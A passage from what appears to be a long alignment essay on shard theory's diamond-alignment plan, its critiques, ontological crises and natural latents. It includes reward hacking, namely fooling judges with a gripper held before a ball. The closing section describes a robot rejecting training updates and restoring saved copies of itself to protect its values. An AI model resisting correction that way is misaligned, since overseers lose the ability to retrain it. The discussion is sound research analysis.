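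Charles Foster, who commented on a draft, suggested putting a text label reading "diamond" under the stone to make the network's diamond concept more active when the reward arrives. The policy gradient update is proportional to a feature's activation, so this should help. But the robot can also see the word, and if it accompanies every rewarded approach, the robot may learn to look for the word. The trainer would need to show some diamonds without the label.

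Turner thinks updates at this early stage are "honest". The robot knows nothing about its training, so it can't avoid the chairs just to protect some other value. If it treats diamonds and chairs differently, that is because its dispositions towards them differ.

The later tasks are harder, such as mazes and games of chess, and each ends with the robot near a diamond. Every task therefore strengthens the diamond-shard, while only mazes strengthen a maze-solving shard. Turner also argues that this early tie will help the diamond concept persist as the robot learns more. The trainer also offers lotteries, penalising the robot for taking two diamonds for certain and rewarding it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so training favours caring about the expected number. Turner accepts that the lotteries may also make the robot care somewhat about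 reward.

Nobody tells the robot what counts as a diamond. The more active its diamond concept is, the more strongly that concept influences the robot to approach. Turner therefore expects the robot to steer towards typical diamonds, without anyone having to decide how pure a stone must be. He thinks some people come to value diamonds in this way.

A diamond maximiser would look for whatever takes the fewest resources to make and still counts as a diamond, so its designer has to define "diamond" exactly. An agent that merely wants lots of diamonds doesn't need such an exact definition, because it can fill a warehouse with ordinary ones and never encounter a borderline case.

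### A toy version of the update

We can see what the contrast cases can and can't do in a very small network that takes one object at a time as input and outputs whether to approach it. It has four features. D is 1 if the object is a diamond, S if it is shiny, O if it is an object of any kind, and L if the trainer judges it to be a diamond.

All the weights start at 0, so the network approaches with probability p = 0.5 whatever it sees. An approach earns a reward r of +1 or −1, and staying put earns nothing, so the expected reward in each case is pr. For a feature with activation x, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that feature's weight is

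r · p(1 − p) · x = 0.25 · r · x.

Each case therefore adds 0.25 times the reward to every feature that is active in it, and adds nothing to the others. These are the cases:

| Case | D | S | O | L | Reward for approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Sapphire | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Five chairs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White shiny object | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Convincing fake, marked as a diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

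And these are the totals for three different batches:

| Cases in the batch | D | S | O | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Diamond, sapphire, chairs, white shiny object | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| The same four and the fake | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 |

When the network trains with only a diamond, the weights on all four features increase equally. This makes the network more likely to approach a diamond, but also more likely to approach a chair, since a chair is an object too. Adding the contrast cases fixes this by making the weights negative for shine and for objects in general.

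One update with the contrast cases makes the network slightly less likely to approach a diamond, because it is punished for approaching an object in three of the four cases. If the learning rate is 1, the active weights now sum to −0.25 for the diamond, −0.5 for the chairs and −0.75 for the sapphire. The diamond's sum is already the highest, and by the fourth update the network approaches the diamond more than half the time, while still becoming less likely to approach the other objects.

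The contrast cases leave D and L exactly tied. More of them wouldn't separate the two unless the trainer made a mistake, since a trainer who is always right marks all the diamonds and nothing else. Any mistake that does separate them favours L. Rewarding the fake raises L but not D, and penalising the network for approaching a real diamond that the trainer took for glass would lower D but not L.

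Suppose the network must choose between a real diamond that the trainer would take for glass and a fake that the trainer would take for a diamond. Both are shiny objects, so only D and L distinguish them. The network is indifferent after the batch with no mistakes, but it prefers the fake after the batch that included one.

Only a very careless trainer would include one fake for every diamond. If there are instead 100 of each of the first four cases and a single fake, D gains 25 and L gains 25.25. L's lead is now only 1 per cent, but a near-tie is still a poor result for someone who wanted a robot that cares about diamonds.

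The toy model leaves out much of what the dispute is about. It assumes that the network has all four features from the start and that they are equally active. If L were half as active as D, it would gain about 12.6 in the larger batch, compared with D's 25, and it would gain nothing if the network lacked that feature. A real network can also build new features and combine old ones. It has to plan over many steps, and it may eventually learn that it is in training.

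### Diamonds, or whatever passes for a diamond

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of the individual pieces of Turner's story, but argued in the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* that it had a fatal flaw. Turner had written that the presence of a diamond would "perfectly classify" the rewarded and penalised cases. Wentworth replied that human trainers make mistakes, so once the AI represents the process that actually produces the rewards, a shard tied to that process will match the rewards better than one tied to diamonds, and training will favour it. This corresponds to L's lead over D in the toy network.

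Turner's main answer is that when reinforcement learning starts, the robot already has a concept of a diamond from pretraining but has never seen anyone judge its approaches. He asks why the updates would build a concept of the judging and connect it to action when a suitable concept already exists. In effect, he is saying that L is 0 at the time that matters.

Pope added that learners find it very hard to work out the hidden cause of their rewards. For example, people have to read neuroscience to learn about their own reward circuitry, because noticing what they enjoy doesn't reveal it. He also thinks that neural networks will more readily memorise a few exceptions to a simple rule than find a complicated rule that covers every case.

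Wentworth partly accepted this, but now argued that if the judges' mistakes follow a simple pattern, the AI doesn't need to understand the whole judging process. He recalled an experiment with human feedback in which an AI that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp to the human judges. An AI could learn this without any idea of who was judging it or how.

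I think this is the better version of the objection because it avoids the argument about timing. A network that has read about jewellery may well have a concept that covers both real diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people. As Wentworth pointed out, the two behave alike in much of the world, since people wear both. So something close to L could be present from the start of training.

Turner dropped the word "perfectly", which he said his argument didn't need. He expects the strength of the diamond-shard to vary fairly smoothly with the number of mistakes the trainer makes. He asked what would go wrong if he rewarded 99 per cent of approaches to cut gems but only 90 per cent to uncut ones, or if he pressed the button a little less often in the first five minutes because he was in a bad mood. Perhaps the robot would like cut gems somewhat more.

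Wentworth answered that these are both the harmless kind of mistake, in which a good action goes unrewarded. The dangerous kind is rewarding the robot for something the trainer doesn't want, such as going to a convincing fake. This holds in the toy model, where a withheld reward has r = 0 and changes no weights, while a rewarded fake moves L ahead. The trainer can penalise the robot for going to fakes, but only those the trainer can recognise.

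Rewarding the robot for a fake diamond still didn't seem dangerous to Turner. The robot would value both diamonds and look-alikes, and many of its other rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games, wouldn't strengthen the look-alike shard much. But the diamonds in a video game are only pictures with no carbon in them, so rewarding the robot for collecting them seems to strengthen the wrong concept. Another commenter worried for a similar reason that a robot trained mostly in simulation might not come to value real diamonds in particular.

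Wentworth and Turner also disagreed about how much a small lead matters. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the amount of information it correctly predicts about the rewards. If every correct prediction doubled a shard's weight, five rewarded fakes would put the look-alike shard ahead by a factor of 32. Turner thought growth was closer to linear, as in the toy model, where five fakes among 100 diamonds give L a lead of 5 per cent. Wentworth later said the exponential form was neither obvious nor essential to his argument. Shards that fit the rewards less well may also die out if training is long and varied enough to find the best fit.

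Pope expected training to produce a large collection of shards, each tied to a slightly different concept of a diamond. The robot might then prefer polished stones to slabs of raw diamond, because its human trainers think of diamonds as jewellery. Wentworth didn't find this reassuring, because imperfect concepts may all fail in the same circumstances, and a group of shards that agree with one another can control the robot's decisions even if the collection as a whole is varied.

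The argument about timing also assumes that what a network learns first shapes what it learns later. One commenter doubted that this holds for very large networks. Each update changes their weights only slightly and strengthens every feature that would have helped, so the network may keep many hypotheses where Turner expects it to elaborate one. The commenter acknowledged that larger networks usually also train on more data, which could restore the effect, but said it would be almost too good to be true if the order of learning were exactly the tool alignment needs. Turner replied that its convenience is no reason for it to fail, and that human learning seems to have some of the same convenient properties.

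Researchers could test much of this by looking inside the network early in training, since Turner says the diamond concept and the diamond-shard should both form long before the robot is dangerous. He also cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that neural networks of different designs learn to classify the examples in common datasets in much the same order. The paper is about classification, but if the order also holds for concepts and values, researchers could learn something about large networks from experiments on small ones.

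By the end of the exchange, the two had moved closer together. Turner agreed that trainers may have to be quite skilful in rewarding the robot in the situations it actually meets. He still denied that they need a reward function that would correctly judge every situation the robot could imagine, and he considers it hopeless to try to build one. Not needing such a function is an advantage of his plan if he is right that the robot won't seek out situations its trainers would misjudge.

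### A goal made of several concepts

Even if the trainer judged perfectly, the concept of a diamond wouldn't be enough to define a goal. The goal must also include what to do about diamonds, such as approach them, own them or make them. Wentworth compares the goal the robot learns to a short sentence composed of concepts it already has, in which "diamond" is only one word.

Turner's plan is meant to produce a robot that fills the world with diamonds, and it rewards the robot for approaching them. Wentworth found no step that rewards it for creating more diamonds, so he expected a robot that wants to be near lots of diamonds but may never think of making one. It might even dislike distant diamonds. He suggested rewarding it for the total amount of diamond in its surroundings.

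The contrast cases don't help here, because they change the object in front of the robot but not the robot's relation to it. In every rewarded case, a diamond exists, the robot sees it, and the robot is getting closer to it. If we gave the toy network a feature for each of these facts, all three would gain the same weight. To separate them, the trainer would need cases such as a diamond that the robot can make but never visit. The choice in the first section between the terminal, the glass and the steel box doesn't separate them either, since a robot that only wants to be close to diamonds would also go to the box.

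Turner agreed that his plan doesn't directly reward making diamonds and said that a trainer could add such a reward. But he thought the robot would probably make diamonds anyway, because he expects the shard for acquiring diamonds to be greedy. As an example, he said he would like humanity to build Dyson swarms, which are vast collections of solar panels around a star, although nobody has ever rewarded him for building one. This shows that people can want things far beyond what they have been rewarded for, but not which extension a robot would make. A robot that likes being near diamonds could just as easily come to want to collect and guard every existing diamond.

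Wentworth's comparison with sentences also bears on the dispute about mistakes. Turner had compared a simple concept, a diamond, with a complicated one, how the trainer judges. If Wentworth is right, the proper comparison is between whole goals. "Make diamonds exist" is longer than "diamond", while "approach things that look like diamonds" is much shorter than a full description of the trainer. The intended goal would then have less of an advantage in simplicity than Turner supposed.

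Wentworth noted that one can spot these problems quickly by asking what would happen if the agent optimised whatever produces its reward. Turner rejects that question for the same reasons he rejects treating reward as the goal, but he accepts the milder question of whether the trainer directly rewards the behaviour that the desired shards should show. Both questions reveal the same flaw in the plan for making diamonds.

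### Fragments that add up to something else

Nate Soares of MIRI was more pessimistic. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), he argued that training around diamonds would at first produce only an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. To make it intelligent, the trainer would have to give it tasks that require thought. The rewards for those tasks would strengthen internal goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

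Turner's answer to this kind of worry is that every task ends with a diamond, so every task reinforces the diamond-shard. But good thinking habits, such as exploring or gathering information before acting, accompany reward in every task, from the maze to chess, as reliably as the diamond does. Turner's story includes a power-seeking shard that forms this way, so he doesn't expect diamonds to be the only thing the robot comes to value across all its tasks.

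Soares also expected the robot's interest in diamonds to consist of several separate interests. The robot might care about glittering things, about stones cut in certain styles, and about being close to diamonds more than about diamonds existing. These interests would do no harm while the robot was weak, because in training they were all satisfied by the same stones. Once the robot is powerful, it can look for whatever satisfies them best, which Soares thinks is unlikely to be diamond.

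The robot must first reconcile the fragments of its values with one another, and Soares argues that the result is very sensitive to how it does so. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this conflict might decide to care about people even when they are far away, or that people nearby matter as little as distant ones. The strongest feeling doesn't always win, either. A person who greatly enjoys mocking her opponents and feels only slightly uneasy about it may side with the unease after reflection. So even a dominant diamond-shard might not survive the robot's reflection, and Soares found almost nothing in Turner's story to show that it would.

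Turner replied by asking why the fragments should form "rather than" a proper diamond-shard and not "in addition to" one. He agreed that getting the diamond-shard to form properly may be hard, and called this a primary way he expected the story to go wrong. But he thought fairly simple changes to the training might be enough, so he regarded the problem as a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

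How much it helps for the robot to value diamond in addition to sparkle depends on how its shards share control. Suppose the robot has a kilogram of matter to use. A kilogram of diamond supplies one unit of diamond and one unit of sparkle, while a kilogram of specially made glitter supplies three units of sparkle and no diamond. The robot gives diamond a weight of 0.6 and sparkle a weight of 0.4. If it simply adds the weighted amounts, the diamond scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and the glitter scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot makes only glitter even though it gives diamond more weight.

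Now suppose instead that each further unit matters less than the one before, so that the robot adds the weighted square roots of the two amounts. If it turns a share x of the matter into diamond, the plan is worth

0.6√x + 0.4√(3 − 2x),

which is largest when x is about 0.79. The same robot, with the same weights, now makes nearly four-fifths of the matter into diamond.

Soares's conclusion fits the first robot, while Turner's hopes fit the second. Turner has said that he would much rather be certain of getting a tenth of the reachable universe than have a 20 per cent chance of getting all of it, as someone would if further units mattered less to them. He also thinks that, other things being equal, including more interests in the bargaining makes it more likely that some of them are the right ones. He may be right about people, but nothing in his training plan makes the robot bargain this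 way, and the lotteries discourage it by rewarding the robot for taking risks to get more diamonds on average.

Soares's last complaint was that Turner had addressed a different problem from MIRI's. MIRI wanted to know how to aim a mind at one simple target with certainty, even given unlimited computing power, because someone who could do that would have learned something general about giving minds goals. Building an AI that probably makes a fair amount of diamond, and spends much of its effort on other things, doesn't teach us this. Turner had said he wasn't trying to build a maximiser, so the two disagree partly about which problem is worth solving. If an AI that values human welfare among other things would be good enough, Turner's version is more useful to study.

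### Inputs that over-activate the concept

Because the plan relies on a graded concept of a diamond, it has to handle inputs that activate the concept too strongly. No learned concept is a perfect detector, so some strange pattern may activate it more than any real diamond does, and a robot guided by the activation would seek out that pattern.

Turner replies by comparing the robot to himself. He values spending time with friends, and he can consider a plan to find whatever would make his mind register "time with friends" as strongly as possible. He predicts that he would end up daydreaming instead of seeing his friends, so the part of him that values friends weighs against the plan. Similarly, a robot that understands itself well enough to search for the input that most strongly activates its diamond concept should also be able to predict that the search won't lead to diamonds, so its diamond-shard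 will weigh against searching.

He tested the reply on a made-up flaw. Suppose the robot's concept of a diamond responds extremely strongly to plans that create diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. The robot may know in the abstract that it would be strongly attracted to such a plan if it worked through the details. But it also knows that the plan produces bacteria rather than diamonds, so it has a reason not to work through them, much as someone trying to eat less has a reason not to stop outside a bakery.

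One reader asked how searching for the plan that most activates a robot's concepts differs from thinking hard. A robot that considers more and more plans and picks the one that looks best is, in effect, doing the same search. The reader couldn't see any difference if the robot considered every possible plan. Turner was confident that the two differ, but he hadn't worked out a general rule for which attractive plans the robot would decline to examine.

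Turner's reply answers the worry that a robot will deliberately seek inputs that excite its own diamond concept. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the robot will meet such an input by accident while comparing plans. He accepts that this will happen to some extent, because the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. If a robot compares 10 equally good plans, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one diamond, it will overrate the winner by about 1.5 diamonds on average. With 1,000 plans the figure is about 3.2, so searching a hundred times as many plans only roughly doubles the error. This supports Turner's guess that the effect isn't very strong, provided the errors are normally distributed. If the concept instead responds wildly to a few rare patterns, a wider search could do much more damage.

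Even if a trainer could reliably tie a robot's decisions to any concept in its world model and keep it from seeking out abnormal inputs, she would still have to choose the concept. Alignment researchers call this outer alignment, the problem of specifying a goal that we would be happy for an AI to pursue, and it predates shard theory. Turner rejects the usual division of alignment into this outer problem and the inner problem of getting the AI to adopt the specified goal. But a trainer who follows his plan must still decide whether to reward approaching diamonds or making them. That choice is easy for diamonds, but Turner expects the story to be harder to tell for human values, where people disagree about which concept the AI should have.

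## What happens to a value when its concept changes

Suppose a trainer has tied a robot's decisions to its concept of a diamond. As the robot keeps learning, it may begin to model the world in terms that the old concept doesn't fit.

A change in its model of physics can leave the variant of AIXI mentioned in the first section with no reason to prefer one plan to another. This agent searches its 50 most probable hypotheses for atoms arranged as they are in diamond, and its utility is the amount of diamond it finds. If its observations convince it of a physics in which atoms aren't basic, it finds no diamond in any of the 50. Every plan then scores zero, although the world contains as many diamonds as before.

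Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of entities and states an agent uses to model the world. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, as in AIXI, since a new theory doesn't change those. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for that.

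### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The agent has a utility function U₀ over the states of its old model, but it now believes a new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state s to a probability distribution over the old states o. The new utility is the old utility one would expect under that distribution:

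U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U₀(o).

To find φ, he compares how the two models respond to the agent's actions. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the matrices of observation probabilities. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. If the maps are good, each model can simulate the other. We can translate a new state into old terms, predict the effect of x with the old model and translate the prediction back, so ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The observations should match as well. De Blanc chooses the two maps that minimise the total mismatch,

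Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second distribution approximates the first. (His printed formula has extra maps in the two observation terms, which makes the matrices the wrong size. This version follows his description in words.)

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and each square next to an end with its old counterpart. The new middle square has no counterpart, so the map gives it about a 50 per cent chance of being each of the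 two old inner squares. As one would hope, the new utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose an agent's old ontology contains only "diamond", with utility 1, and "no diamond", with utility 0. Its new ontology distinguishes natural diamond, lab-grown diamond and graphite, and φ gives these probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.1 of counting as diamond. The new utility of a lab-grown diamond is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The same calculation gives 1 for natural diamond and 0.1 for graphite. Each new utility equals the probability of counting as diamond because the old utilities were 1 and 0.

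These numbers greatly affect what the agent chooses. Suppose the utilities of separate pieces add up, and the same money buys one natural diamond, ten lab-grown stones or a thousand lumps of graphite. The three purchases are worth 1, 7 and 100, so the agent buys graphite. If graphite's utility of 0.1 were instead the probability that the designer had graphite in mind, the whole purchase would have a 90 per cent chance of being worthless, because either all the lumps count or none do.

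Giving graphite a chance of 0 would prevent this, but the 0 needs a justification. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond provides one, since it requires each carbon atom to bond to four others and those in graphite bond to only three. It would also raise the chance for lab-grown stones to 1. De Blanc's procedure can use only the agent's actions and observations. A robot that can scratch things will find that graphite behaves quite differently from diamond. If the robot can only test which element a sample contains, it has little reason to separate graphite, lab-grown diamonds and mined diamonds, since all three are carbon. Neither test would reveal whether the robot's owner cares where a stone came from. So the choice of φ determines most of what the agent will pursue, and the procedure bases that choice on prediction alone.

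### Objections to the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and doesn't offer it as a solution. It covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, and how to handle continuous models. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes de Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt, and adds that much work remains to determine which changes to a model leave its answers the same. De Blanc reasonably requires that φ be nearly a perfect match when the two models are nearly identical, but this requirement helps least when the change is large.

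One critic thought that the agent should rarely have to construct φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually comes with a translation from the old one. Special relativity, for example, specifies how the old velocities relate to the new ones. The critic's larger complaint was that U₁ may not be what the agent wants. Suppose the agent thought its world was a line of 10 positions and wanted to get as far along as possible, and it now sees 100 positions, ten for each old one. If φ maps each group of ten to its old position, utility rises only once every ten positions. Moving from position 40 to position 49 then gains the agent nothing, although moving on to position 50 gains it a whole unit.

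Another reader replied that φ can smooth out the steps because it gives probabilities. In the corridor, for example, if the old utilities of the four squares had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's map would give the five new squares utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But this smoothness comes from where the fitted probabilities happened to fall, and the method doesn't require it. The critic wanted the designer to give the agent preferences about its own preferences, such as a preference for smooth or simple ones, and to let it choose among the utility functions that agree on average with the old one.

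The map φ also has to be right about nearly all possible futures, because the agent will search through them for the one with the highest translated utility. A single terrible future that φ translates into a good one may be enough to ruin the plan. A researcher who raised this problem in connection with learning human values also doubted that the map could handle a concept like autonomy, which is much harder to translate than diamonds and may not correspond to anything useful for an AI's predictions.

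### Refinement, splitting, merging and elimination

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that researchers had been treating several problems as one. He distinguished between changes in how finely a model describes the world, changes in context, and goals whose object turns out not to exist. To understand what happens to a value, it helps to ask how much of the old concept remains in the new ontology.

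Refining a concept preserves all of the value tied to it. A child who learns that diamonds are carbon atoms in a lattice still sorts stones the same way but knows more about each one. Every new state belongs to exactly one old state, so the mapping φ contains only zeros and ones. The change in the concept of energy was close to a refinement. In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that the concept changed with relativity but that there was only one serious candidate for the name.

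The concept of jade split in the nineteenth century, when chemists found that the name covered two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. A map back to the old ontology counts both as jade, so a collector who follows it will be indifferent between them. She may not want to be indifferent if all the carvings that made her love jade were nephrite. But her old ontology didn't distinguish the two, so translating her old utility gives her no basis for preferring one. Armstrong's example is temperature, which split into the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the feeling of being hot or cold.

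Merging concepts removes a distinction the agent used to make. In *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, Richard Ngo considers someone who values not betting, then learns enough about uncertainty to see every action as a kind of bet. If the new ontology contains only bets of various sizes, φ has to map some of them to the old category of not betting. If it can't, every action gets the same mixture of the old utilities, and the value no longer influences any choice.

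Elimination leaves nothing for the old concept to refer to. Armstrong mentions the air and fire of the ancient four elements, which he thinks have no real successors in physics, although his interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that people still agree well enough about what is air and what is water. Pärnpuu gives the example of a program whose goal is to find his sister, when he has no sister. De Blanc's method handles such cases awkwardly, because the probabilities that φ assigns to a new state must add up to 1. Unless the old ontology already had a state for "there is no such thing", φ has to translate the new state into states that include the old concept, even if nothing in the new ontology corresponds to it.

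### Which values would survive

Ngo worries that a more sophisticated ontology would have no natural place for many human values. He thinks of these values as generalisations of heuristics that people learn for satisfying innate drives, which are themselves proxies for genetic fitness. Heuristics tend to rely on messy concepts, and someone who comes to understand such a concept deeply may find it hard to keep caring about it, especially on a large scale. He suggests that even happiness might not make much sense as a concept given a complete understanding of minds.

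This is more of a problem for shard theory than for most accounts of value. Pope and Turner say that values form in almost the same way as learned heuristics, so if Ngo is right about what happens to those heuristics, he is right about shards too.

One commenter replied to the betting example that buying groceries carries little risk, while betting involves high risk for a high reward, so a person can know all about uncertainty and still oppose betting. On this view, the concepts only seem to merge, because a more sophisticated ontology can still distinguish betting from buying groceries. Another commenter argued similarly that happiness is a useful part of models of human beings, and that if future decision-makers drop it, they will have chosen to use models without it.

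Thane Ruthenis, also commenting, argued that real values survive any change of ontology. People didn't stop valuing one another when they learned that they consist of atoms. A child who is looking forward to a cake and finds there isn't one changes his beliefs but keeps his values. Other readers objected that some values depend on what exists. If an agent cares only about conscious experience and learns that its universe contains none, it has nothing else to value. Ruthenis accepted this and said such an agent would regard its universe as worthless.

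He also suggested that robustness to such changes might be what defines a value. That would make the claim true by definition, and therefore uninformative. Whenever someone stopped caring about something, we could say that it had never been a real value. This definition would be little help to a designer who wants diamonds if the robot lost interest in them.

### Extending a concept on purpose

Armstrong treats these changes as one problem that ranges in difficulty from deciding whether a repainted car is still a car to handling a new fundamental physics. He uses "model splintering" for cases where the features behind a goal stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the concept to the new situation.

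In one of Armstrong's test cases, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the text always agree, so the AI doesn't need to separate them. Later it can change the text. Armstrong wants it to notice that the two features no longer always match and to produce several candidates for what its reward was about.

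A concept could split in very many ways. For example, an AI might be trained to classify pictures that show either a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a single 0 would classify the pictures just as well. Armstrong found that new, unlabelled pictures can help identify which features to consider. If the AI sees many pictures of a 0 above a 1, it should consider the top and bottom digits, and if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should consider the halves.

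Once it has several candidates, the AI can combine them cautiously, for instance by adding the logarithms of how well it does on each. Suppose a robot that learned to value jade can dig up a tonne of stone and gives nephrite a weight of 0.9 and jadeite 0.1. If it adds the weighted amounts, it digs only nephrite. With logarithms it maximises

0.9 log n + 0.1 log(1 − n),

where n is the share of nephrite, and digs 900 kilograms of nephrite and 100 of jadeite. The collector doesn't lose everything if the robot has backed the wrong mineral.

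Filan raised a case in which caution doesn't help. He wants his bank balance to be high, and his behaviour so far fits that. It fits equally well with wanting the balance to be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low from then on. After that point the two goals are opposites, so no compromise serves both. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore a sudden reversal unless the person's behaviour gives some sign of one. He said the same of diamonds, because the preferences of the people who first collected them should be clear and there is no reason for those preferences to flip later. He called his cautious mixing a placeholder and accepted that people use their own judgement to decide which differences matter.

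Armstrong has also written a general formalism for translating between two models' features and comparing the probabilities the models assign. It can describe any change of ontology, but he isn't sure it is useful for anything except thinking. He thinks how well concepts extrapolate is mostly an experimental question.

### Natural latents

Armstrong's extrapolations need someone to judge them, so John Wentworth, Turner's main opponent in the dispute over diamonds, offers a different approach by looking for concepts that translate without such judgement. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite evidence that different minds often share concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must have identified most of its possible meanings beforehand. Researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can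 sometimes merge parts of different networks. But two models can make identical predictions while using quite different concepts, so the evidence doesn't guarantee that a particular concept will carry over.

They ask when there is a guarantee. Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions about both parts but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

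P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The other is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about Λ, in bits. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it from any reasonably large portion, and once we know it, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no information about a distant one.

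Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent variable mediates between two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, it determines any variable that can be read off from each part separately. This is because Bob's variable must capture everything the two parts have in common, including any such variable. So if Alice's variable is natural, she can be sure it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses.

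This is the only way Alice can get this guarantee, provided her own variable mediates too. The conditions allow Bob to use X₁ itself as his explanation, and Alice's variable is then a function of his only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine her variable too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The results also hold approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in the first. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

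For example, two chips might come from one stone, which is either diamond or glass and either blue or clear. Each chip shows both the material and the colour. The material alone meets the redundancy condition, but it doesn't mediate, because it doesn't explain why the chips share a colour. Material and colour together meet both conditions. The theorem needs only redundancy from the old concept, so any later theory that fully explains what the chips have in common must still determine whether the stone is diamond. A robot that values diamonds can therefore replace its whole account of the stone with a new physics and still have the information it needs to find diamonds.

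The proof guarantees that the new theory keeps the information needed to recover "diamond", which is weaker than guaranteeing that the robot will still value diamonds. The function that recovers the concept may be hard to compute, and the proof doesn't connect it to the robot's decisions. If the concept "jade" splits in two, the old concept survives as "nephrite or jadeite", but the robot still has to decide whether to care about both.

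The approximate version also limits only average uncertainty, which can be low even if uncertainty is high in the cases an ambitious agent is likely to reach. If one stone in 10,000 is completely ambiguous between diamond and something else, and all the others are clear, the average is 0.0001 bits. But an agent that manufactures only the ambiguous kind has a full bit of uncertainty about every stone it makes.

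Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why many minds might use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts have in common, which suits a system that can pass on only limited information. It is also the largest variable recoverable from any single part, which suits a system that mustn't depend on one input. They offer this as a reasonable expectation, not a theorem, and it is more plausible for a concept like temperature than for one like friendship.

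### Reward that keeps crediting the old concept

Turner's plan for training around diamonds doesn't include a translation. He expects the diamond-shard to stay tied to its concept for other reasons, the most mechanical of which is continued reward. The robot's self-supervised learning keeps producing new concepts, some perhaps quite alien, but the robot still uses the diamond concept to reach each reward, so the updates keep crediting that concept. Turner describes this as a kind of "job security" for the concept.

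A new concept would be like the thought of reward that arrived late in the small juice network. It could gain little weight while the robot reliably approached diamonds, but it could gain more whenever a hard new task came up. This is consistent with Turner's claim, which is only that the robot won't come to act exclusively on the new concepts.

Once reward stops, reward updates can no longer protect the value by moving the robot's decisions onto a new concept, but self-supervised learning can still change the old one. Suppose the weight from the diamond feature to the decision to approach is 5, and the feature has an activation of 1 when a diamond is present, so the robot approaches with probability 0.99. Further prediction training then reorganises the network so that other features mostly represent diamonds, and the old feature's activation falls to 0.3. The probability of approach drops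 to about 0.82. If the old feature's activation falls to 0, the probability is 0.5, and the robot is as likely to ignore a diamond as to approach it, even though its representation of diamonds has improved.

If the trainer is still giving rewards, she can repair this damage. As the robot approaches diamonds less reliably, the updates get larger again, but they strengthen whatever is active when it next reaches a diamond. That may be the new concept of a diamond, a feature such as sparkle, or both. Continued reward therefore protects the rewarded behaviour well, but protects the value only if the training still includes contrast cases that separate diamonds from their proxies.

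Even when the mechanism works, the robot's values may lag behind its knowledge if the shard stays attached to an early, crude representation. A robot that has learned to recognise synthetic glass might keep approaching it, because the feature that drives approach hasn't changed. Keeping the old representation preserves the value only if that representation was right to begin with.

### An agent that guards its own values

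Turner expects a more capable robot to take over from its designers and protect its diamond value itself. Once it understands how training changes it, it can reject updates that would make it care less about diamonds, for the same reason that the rubbish-collecting AI would leave the reward button alone. The robot could try updates on a copy first, set alarms for sudden changes and restore a saved version of itself if one went off. It could also inspect its own network to find the concept it wants to protect, which would give it an advantage over its designers.
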